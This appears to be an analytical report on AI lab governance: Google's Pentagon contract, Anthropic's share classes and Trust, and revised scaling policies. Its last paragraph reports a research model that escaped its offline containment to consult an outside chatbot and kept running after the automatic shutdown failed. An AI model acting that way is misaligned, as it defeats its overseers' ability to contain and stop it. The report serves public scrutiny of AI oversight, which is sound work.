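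| Date | Document | Rule on military use and surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Sale agreement, as Hassabis described it | No military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology |
| 2018 | Google's AI principles | No AI for weapons meant mainly to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| February 2025 | Revised principles | No banned uses; Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights |
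| April 2026 | Pentagon contract, as reported | Any lawful government purpose, with a statement that some uses are not intended |

Google's 2018 pledge was already narrower than the terms of DeepMind's sale, since it allowed military work other than weapons. It still had some effect. That year Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also said it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have lost the contract anyway.

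On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. He argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail in a global competition over AI. This is a serious argument, and a person who thinks democracies need the best technology could change their mind about military work without caring about the revenue.

However, the argument does not explain why Google had to remove both prohibitions. As Turner points out, Google could have helped democratic governments with missile defence, for example, and still refused to supply weapons that choose their own targets. As far as anyone has reported, no government had yet threatened Google over the pledge. Removing it also gave Google access to a market where its competitors were already looking for customers.

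Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles" and described a test under which a project's benefits must substantially outweigh its harms. Google may well apply that test conscientiously. But managers now decide case by case, when they already know how much a contract is worth, whereas under the old rule employees knew in advance what Google would refuse.

### The Pentagon contract

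In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Google signed on 27 April, and a Pentagon official confirmed the agreement to Bloomberg. *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Google described it as an amendment to an existing contract.

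Outsiders know only some of the contract's terms. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" came from one anonymous source who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. According to Nolan, the agreement states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told her that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google would even have to remove technical safeguards that prevented a lawful use the government wanted.

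In a statement quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that Google also repeated its view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That view matters less if Google cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models on classified networks.

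More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse, and the number of signatures soon reached about 1,000, or about 0.5% of the roughly 190,000 people employed by Google's parent company. By contrast, nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave in November 2023. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Project Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff once used to organise. Management never announced the deal internally.

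Turner had expected a petition to fail and instead tried to persuade one very valuable employee, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean. Dean, Hassabis and Legg had all promised in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body, and had lunch with Dean in March 2026. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in its court case, but the Pentagon contract went ahead. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that a threat would have won at least some binding terms. But Google might have refused to give way even to Dean.

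The campaign may have slowed the deal. In a New York Times report that Turner reproduces, people familiar with the talks said some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Project Maven. Its earlier restraint hurt Google commercially long afterwards by making it look like an unreliable supplier. A company that wants defence contracts has a reason to show that its staff cannot block such contracts.

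Turner resigned in June, the same month that *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported a Google director's departure over the contracts. Two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori had joined to work on electricity grids and stopped working the day after the deal became known. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), she also told the BBC that, in principle, she could never criticise Google in her lifetime. Google replied that it gives staff safe ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation.

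Dean left in August to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. No public evidence links his departure to the Pentagon. He told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. But Google will be both an investor in the company and its cloud provider, which makes Google a potential superstakeholder from the start.

Google has kept some limits. *Why I left Google DeepMind* reports that the company stopped bidding for a military drone contract after an ethics review. Turner, who has no reason to flatter Google, took this as evidence that its reviews sometimes change its decisions. They seem to work best when a project is obviously a weapon, but a company that supplies a general-purpose model for any lawful use cannot tell whether the model will be used in weapons.

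### How much was commercial pressure?

DeepMind's history is poor evidence for amoral drift in its original form. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of its votes, so a hostile bidder could not have taken over the company and forced a change of policy. The refusal of 2021 is also hard to call inevitable, because Page, Brin and Pichai could probably have given DeepMind independent directors if they had wanted to. They had strong reasons to keep control of DeepMind, but the founders' votes left them unusually free to give it up.

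Commercial competition partly explains the Pentagon contract, since OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. But Google also faced a threat from the government, which could label it a supply-chain risk. Turner warned colleagues that Google was exposed because of its many government contracts and its antitrust cases. A state-owned laboratory would have been even less able to refuse the contract. Nobody outside Google can say whether the money or the threat mattered more.

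Google accepted the terms that Anthropic refused, even though its wealth might seem to give it more room for caution than a younger company has. Wealth from other businesses can pay for restraint, but it also gives a government more to attack. That does not mean Google had no choice. Turner's proposal would have allowed many military uses, and there is no public sign that Google's leaders ever offered it to the Pentagon.

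The best defence of Google is that it paid for research few other owners would have supported. In 2019 alone DeepMind lost £477 million, more than four times what OpenAI's donors gave in total. AlphaFold came out of those years, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. An independent DeepMind would probably have had to find customers much sooner, or take money from investors who wanted products.

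This is a good defence of the sale, but a weaker one of what Google did afterwards. DeepMind's leaders had wanted independent directors as well as Google's money, and Google could have paid for AlphaFold under that arrangement too, though it might have been less generous to a laboratory it did not control. Google's patience also depended on its search business being safe. Once ChatGPT threatened that business, Google moved many of the same researchers to Gemini.

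Hassabis now wants outside regulation. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes his July 2026 proposal for a standards body within the American government to oversee all frontier laboratories. Unlike the independent board he once sought, such a body could bind Google's competitors as well as Google. But it would belong to the same government that had just demanded AI for any lawful use, so it might restrain the companies without limiting how the Pentagon uses AI.

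## Anthropic: from a research company to the stock market, 2021–2026

Anthropic's founders prepared for commercial pressure more thoroughly than the founders of DeepMind or OpenAI had. They gave outsiders the right to choose most of the company's directors, and when Anthropic went public in November 2026, the shares it sold did not give investors control. Earlier that year it had refused terms that the Pentagon demanded, at some cost to its business. These are better counterexamples to the claim that restraint was bound to erode than anything at DeepMind or OpenAI. But the outsiders have never publicly overruled the founders, and Anthropic has committed itself to spending far more money than it has.

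### A third laboratory

Former employees told Nolan that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei.

If AI development is a dangerous race, starting another laboratory would seem to make it more dangerous. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to three raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%, if enmity and maximum ability are both 1 and no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Anthropic argues that it can start a "race to the top". A careful company that also succeeds commercially would show its rivals that they can afford to be careful, and customers and recruits would begin to expect caution from every company.

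For this to work, the newcomer has to change how the others behave. In the same example, Anthropic's arrival would have to reduce every team's enmity from 1 to two thirds just to bring the risk back to 50%. The model may overstate the risk because it leaves out customers and regulators who might reward safety, but it shows that the newcomer's own caution is not enough.

The theory also makes commercial success part of the safety plan. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it could foster a race to the top only if it was technically and commercially viable, and that public benefit and profit were often "strongly synergistic". Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped to design the trust, describe the founders' view in similar terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The founders have a point, because other companies won't copy the practices of one that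 has failed. But the theory supplies a safety reason for almost any decision that makes money. People who believe it may find it hard to notice when money has become the real reason, so they need somebody outside management to tell them.

### Who chooses the directors

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors weigh the public's interests against profit, but does not make them answer to the public, because normally only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic argued that people who might suffer from a catastrophe, unlike customers and suppliers, have no contract with the company and nothing to bargain with. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was supposed to act as a different kind of shareholder on their behalf. The documents for the company's first investment round in 2021 included an early version of the trust, so investors knew about it from the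 start.

In the prospectus of October 2026, Anthropic set out five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
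| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that Dario Amodei was said to own only about 2% of the company. The next month the company was asking shareholders to approve the founders' extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

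*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how Class F, a single share, works. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together the seven own about a tenth of Anthropic, and Class F lets them keep control even after they have given most of that away.

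This arrangement blocks the takeover that Hart and Zingales described. A bidder could buy every publicly traded share in the company and still lose every general vote. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, when Class F disappears, the directors will start to serve staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile bids. Founder control is not unusual, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic's unusual feature is the Trust, which is supposed to check the founders.

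The Trust has the right to choose four of the seven directors, but it has been slow to use it. By November 2024 it could elect a majority of the board, which then had five members. It did not fill a fourth seat until April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned the following month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in early October that nobody had replaced him. The Trust's directors then held three of the six occupied seats, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The Trust lacked a majority during those months because of its own delay, not pressure from investors.

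The trustees have also changed. The company's board chose the first five in 2023, including Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Only one of them, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, was still a trustee in October 2026. The other trustees were then Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems right. Trustees with these backgrounds may well stand up to a chief executive, but they will depend on others to judge whether a model is dangerous.

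The trustees can ask the company for information, although it may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could replace directors who ignored a danger, and the new directors could then replace the chief executive, but this would be a slow way to stop a model due for release within a week. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to leave such a decision to the board. OpenAI's safety committee has written authority over such decisions. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of two directors the Trust had chosen.

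### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and did not want to be stuck with a bad design, so it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. It did not publish the size of that majority. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that nobody could judge the Trust's independence without that figure.

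The figure usually given, 85%, was only one part of the rule. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the certificate as it stood in mid-2024, when there were two routes. One was a vote of all shareholders, with a threshold of 75% until November 2025 and 85% afterwards. The other required separate majorities among the founders, the first-round investors and the later investors, with thresholds of 75%, 50% and 75% from November 2025.

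The second route could be much easier than the first. Suppose that out of every 100 votes the founders held 20, the first-round investors 10, the later investors 40 and everybody else 30. The first route would take 85 votes. The second would take 15 from the founders, 5 from the first-round investors and 30 from the later investors, or 50 in all, and the other shareholders would have no say.

Either route also needed the support of at least 75% of the directors, which on a board of seven means six. At least three of the Trust's four directors would therefore have had to agree to weaken the Trust, and the trustees could have dismissed any director who seemed likely to agree. No majority of shareholders could have changed the certificate alone, so the 2024 rules were more protective than the 85% figure suggests, as long as the Trust kept its seats filled.

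The rules have changed at least twice since:

| Date of the rules | How others could weaken the Trust without the trustees' consent |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024, applying until November 2025 | 75% of all votes, or simple majorities of three groups (founders, first-round investors, later investors); plus 75% of directors |
| Mid-2024, applying from November 2025 | 85% of all votes, or 75%, 50% and 75% of the same groups; plus 75% of directors |
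| September 2026 | No route in the certificate, as loops reads it; possibly one in the unpublished trust agreement |
| After the listing | The founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus |

In late October, while Anthropic was courting investors, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. The prospectus followed four days later. If Mowshowitz is right, the biggest change is that the founders now need employees' consent to abolish the Trust, rather than investors' consent as under the old separate route. This prevents shareholders from abolishing the Trust for profit and the founders from abolishing it alone.

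It also recreates part of the situation at OpenAI in November 2023. Trustees who blocked an important product would threaten the wealth of the people who could overrule them. Anthropic's early employees came mostly from the AI safety community and might have sided with the trustees. But the company now employs more than 5,000 people, and former employees told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

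Nobody outside the company seems able to defend the Trust if insiders turn against it. The Trust has a purpose but no beneficiaries who could sue on their own behalf. Morley and colleagues say its terms can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. This arrangement may be a routine feature of Delaware law, useful only when trustees neglect their duties, but it gives the public no representative. Anthropic was never a charity, so it cannot count on a rescue like the one two attorneys general gave OpenAI's nonprofit.

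### The money

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns. Its nearest equivalent to a cap is a Public Benefit Fund, into which it put about 5% of its shares before the listing. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price and carry no ordinary votes. The OpenAI Foundation, by comparison, received about 26% of OpenAI.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's November article on its quarterly results. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that investors put in $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, which exceeded OpenAI's for the first time. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November, but its value soon fell.

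Some of the money came from governments that Dario Amodei distrusted. In a July 2025 memo to employees, which Wired published, he said that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators, and that hopes of further investment could give such governments a soft influence over the company. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September.

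Anthropic had no published rule against such investors, so it broke no promise. Still, this is an unusually frank example of a chief executive setting aside a moral objection because he expected to fall behind otherwise. Matuschak had warned about this kind of pressure. Amodei did at least acknowledge the moral drawback to his staff instead of denying it.

Anthropic sold shares to two of its suppliers as well as to the public when it listed on the stock market. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) estimates that the offering and a private sale alongside it raised about $117 billion after costs. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which halved the $20 billion of further financing Anthropic could still request from it. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it the money to pay for it, bought about $1 billion. Both companies are now superstakeholders,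 providing Anthropic with computers, capital and credit. Google's shares are non-voting and give it no say over the board, but Anthropic would find it hard to ignore a company it depends on for all three.

Investors evidently did not insist on control, since they bought the shares although the prospectus warned that holders of Class A shares would generally be unable to affect any vote. This counts against the idea that a frontier laboratory can raise enough money only by giving in to investors. They may have paid so much because they do not expect the Trust to cost them anything, and the trustees have given them no reason to think otherwise.

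Anthropic's spending commitments create a commercial pressure that no class of share can remove, because the founders and trustees can see it without being told by shareholders. Mowshowitz estimated the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in October, and Fortune reported a total of about $895 billion after an amended filing in November. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic had around $131 billion in hand before the offering, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could afford to delay a model for a few months. It could not hold back its best models for years and still pay for the computers it has ordered.

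### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic had a contract with the American military worth up to $200 million. It allowed a wide range of work but excluded using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company an ultimatum to accept any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to remove the two exclusions.

The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic stood to lose much more than the contract, because defence contractors would have to keep Claude out of their military work.

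Reports of the court rulings seem to conflict because Anthropic brought two cases. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the government's measures. *The Trust*, an anonymous essay, quotes her calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different law while that case continued. Neither ruling was a final judgment on whether the government could exclude the company.

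This is the clearest case of restraint holding under real pressure at any of the three organisations. Anthropic kept the two exclusions even though the Pentagon, a powerful customer, wanted them gone and the company stood to lose money and ground to rivals. On these exclusions, the evidence contradicts the claim in *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai) that the Pentagon captured Anthropic's mission before Wall Street could.

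However, the refusal cost Anthropic less than it seems. By June the company was projecting revenue of $47 billion a year, which made the $200 million contract worth about a day and a half of revenue. Revenue was lower in February, and the designation could have cost far more, but three months after the ultimatum investors valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion. Anthropic showed that it would give up some revenue for its principles, but because it kept its investors, the refusal doesn't show what it would do if those principles threatened its place at the frontier.

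*The Trust* notes that the two exclusions held while the company's conditional promise to pause development under its Responsible Scaling Policy did not, and suggests that flat prohibitions last longer than conditional ones. This is plausible, because a company that promises to stop if a danger appears gets to judge whether it has appeared, whereas anyone can see whether a contract still excludes autonomous weapons. But one case of each is too few to establish a rule, and the promise to pause threatened much more revenue.

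The dispute is less encouraging for the race to the top. Anthropic set a public standard, though doing so did it some harm, and OpenAI, xAI and Google took the opportunity to supply the Pentagon in its place. Its refusal kept Claude out of those uses but probably did little to prevent them. Anthropic's managers also made the decision, so it is better evidence of their character than of whether the trustees would restrain them.

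### The allies it lost

On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that month that he had warned of human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

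Coxon's resignation carries some weight because Coxon had seen the company from inside and gave up a job there, but it is a single case, and many safety researchers stayed. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler's acquaintances are not a representative sample, and part of their fear may follow from Anthropic's success. If the leading company is likely to be the first to build a dangerous system, then whichever company leads will seem the most dangerous, however careful it is.

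That does not fully answer the criticism, because Anthropic chose to be in front. Its founders argued that a careful leader would influence the others. A spokesperson gave Fortune much the same answer in November 2026, saying that Anthropic had sought to show that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained "true to our vision". Neither point directly answers the protesters, who do not deny that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals but were asking it to stop doing something that all of these companies do.

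Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI speed up the development of AI, that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails, and that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide agreement. These statements may be accurate, and a company selling shares has to disclose its risks. But they are far from the founders' theory in 2023, which was that Anthropic needed to be near the frontier to study dangerous systems and set an example. By 2026 the company was telling investors that its survival depended on building those systems first.

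## Promises to pause and models held back, 2019–2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept finished models from the public and interrupted training, which costs a laboratory money more directly than limiting its investors' votes does. Most of these delays lasted weeks or months. In 2023 Anthropic also promised to pause for as long as its safeguards were not ready, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. As far as outsiders know, it had never had to pause under it. The withdrawal is some of the best evidence that competition erodes restraint, because Anthropic cited what its rivals were likely to do as a main reason.

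### Two delays before the boom

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text. OpenAI released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and in November the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It called this a staged release and said in August that misuse of the latest version, or a partner's findings, could still change the plan. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the approach was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

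Competition did not shorten the delay. By August, OpenAI had spoken to five organisations that had replicated GPT-2, according to VentureBeat, and other developers released larger models that autumn. OpenAI still kept to its schedule because it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. But by then the delay did little to protect the public. It also cost OpenAI hardly any revenue, since the company did not start selling access to its language models until 2020.

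In 2022, Anthropic had a working first version of Claude about half a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but kept it for safety research. In hindsight, this may have been the most commercially damaging delay of all, because ChatGPT made OpenAI the best-known AI company in the world. But nobody knew in spring 2022 how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic did not knowingly give up that position. As a young company, it may also have had too few computers and staff to serve millions of people.

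OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had demonstrated a conversational model the year before without releasing it to the general public, and it announced a rival chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks. Anthropic offered Claude to customers in March 2023. Anthropic's caution had delayed the chatbot race by a few months at most. By its own account, the delay ended because competitors had caught up rather than because anyone had learned that Claude was safe.

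### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready or pause development and deployment, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

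Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It required software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic activated it in May 2025. Announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said it had put ASL-3 in place alone at reasonable cost, and that the rule had pushed staff to build better safeguards. It had left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them.

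The promise also had some influence on competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require frontier developers to publish such documents. This is the best evidence for Anthropic's idea of a race to the top. But the companies copied the testing and paperwork more readily than the willingness to stop regardless of what other developers did.

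By 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted policies that made their safeguards depend partly on what rivals did. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival was passing a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the danger, and remain more protective than the rival. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether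 other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these on paper, because it requires OpenAI to make a public announcement and keep its protections above the rival's level. But a careless company could still set off a series of reductions. If the rival has half of OpenAI's protections, OpenAI could cut its own to a little over half, and a third company could then cite OpenAI to justify its own cuts.

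### What replaced the promise in February 2026

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and set public goals for safety, which it said were "not hard commitments". It would delay a dangerous model only in certain circumstances, which depended on its competitors.

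These circumstances concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The old and new promises compare as follows for such a model, leaving aside the escape clause of 2024:

| Situation | Old promise | New promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead has gone |
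| Every close competitor has strong safety measures | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic's own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| At least one close competitor is careless | Stop until the safeguards are ready | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell which situation applies | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Use its best judgement |

The third situation is probably the most common. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of taking strong precautions. The chance that all four do is 41%. Anthropic also requires "strong evidence" about each competitor, which it will rarely have, because laboratories keep much of their security and testing secret. The new promise therefore applies mainly when Anthropic is far ahead or the whole industry is already taking strong precautions.

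Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the selection argument applied to Anthropic itself, and it has some force, but only if the pause is long and the rivals are close behind. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen" and said it was preparing for it. Because Anthropic loosened the rule in advance, the change is a clear example of what Dafoe calls vicarious selection.

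Anthropic also said that the science was unsettled. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the danger is low, but these results are not enough to show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Evidence this uncertain is unlikely to persuade other companies and governments, but the uncertainty is a poor reason for Anthropic to drop its own promise. A company that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can still wait, and Anthropic had activated ASL-3 under the same kind of uncertainty.

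Anthropic's final reason was that it might be unable to build the higher safeguards. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and Anthropic had expected government help that did not come. It said policy in Washington had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic deserves credit for changing the rule openly instead of defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them. But people who worried about AI had valued the promise because it covered the case in which safeguards were not ready. If no company could protect a model from theft by a foreign state, the old rule required Anthropic to stop.

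Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the change in a list of decisions that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply in full. Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had been commercially costly, such as strict biological safeguards, support for a Californian safety law and the delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agreed that these had cost Anthropic a good deal but thought that other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

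Flexibility is useful when a rule proves badly designed, and some of the new rules are stricter than the old ones. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely on the grounds that its competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both approve the risk report. Outside experts must review reports on highly capable models if Anthropic has removed important details. These changes give outsiders more information and let the trustees withhold approval. But they cost far less than an open-ended pause, so they do not show that Anthropic would tighten a rule when doing so was expensive.

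The board can change the policy again after consulting the trustees, but doesn't need their consent. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July, compared with three between September 2023 and May 2025. Many of the revisions may have been minor, but outsiders can't easily rely on a rule that changes every month or so.

In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that the intensity of the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the danger that AI systems act on their own against people's wishes. He thought legislation was the only solution. Anthropic dropped its promise the following month.

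### What the companies held back in 2026

After Anthropic withdrew its promise, both companies held models back more often than before:

| Announced or reported | What the company held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | About two months, until it put a model of the same class on general sale |
| August | OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest models | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer |
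| September | OpenAI stopped training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Until it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |

Anthropic restricted Mythos because it could break into computer systems. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June, it added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

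Safety seems the best explanation for the delay, because defenders needed time to repair their software before attackers had the same tool. A shortage of computing power may have contributed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, puts the price of Mythos Preview at $125 per million tokens (the fragments of words a model produces), compared with $40 for the leading public models in November. A company might charge that much, and want few customers, if the model were expensive to run. The delay also brought good publicity, since Anthropic could present itself as both careful and ahead. But two months of sales of the strongest model available would have been a lot to give up for publicity.

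OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July and a separate discovery about a model called Astra, which the company said might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). While it isolated its research computers from the internet and improved its monitoring, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on the newest models it meant to release.

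OpenAI said the work had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's revenue in the three months to June was $6.7 billion, so even the higher figure equals about five hours' revenue, though it excludes the cost of the pause itself. The new monitoring may cost more in the long run. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that would reduce the amount of monitored work a company can do by a sixth, or about two months' work a year.

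Some observers suspected another motive. The Chinese business news site Yicai reported online speculation that laboratories would start to blame safety whenever a training run went badly, since outsiders cannot easily tell which was the real reason. It also noted that OpenAI slowed down while investors were complaining that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. That pressure makes the pause more impressive if the reason was safety, but it would also have given OpenAI a motive to disguise a failure. The public break-in makes the company's explanation more believable than a disguised failure. Altman said the next model would still come out soon and the pause would affect later ones.

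Despite the August improvements, on 20 September a research model found a gap in the system meant to keep it offline and used it to consult an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended work on its most capable models with tools and abandoned training the model involved.

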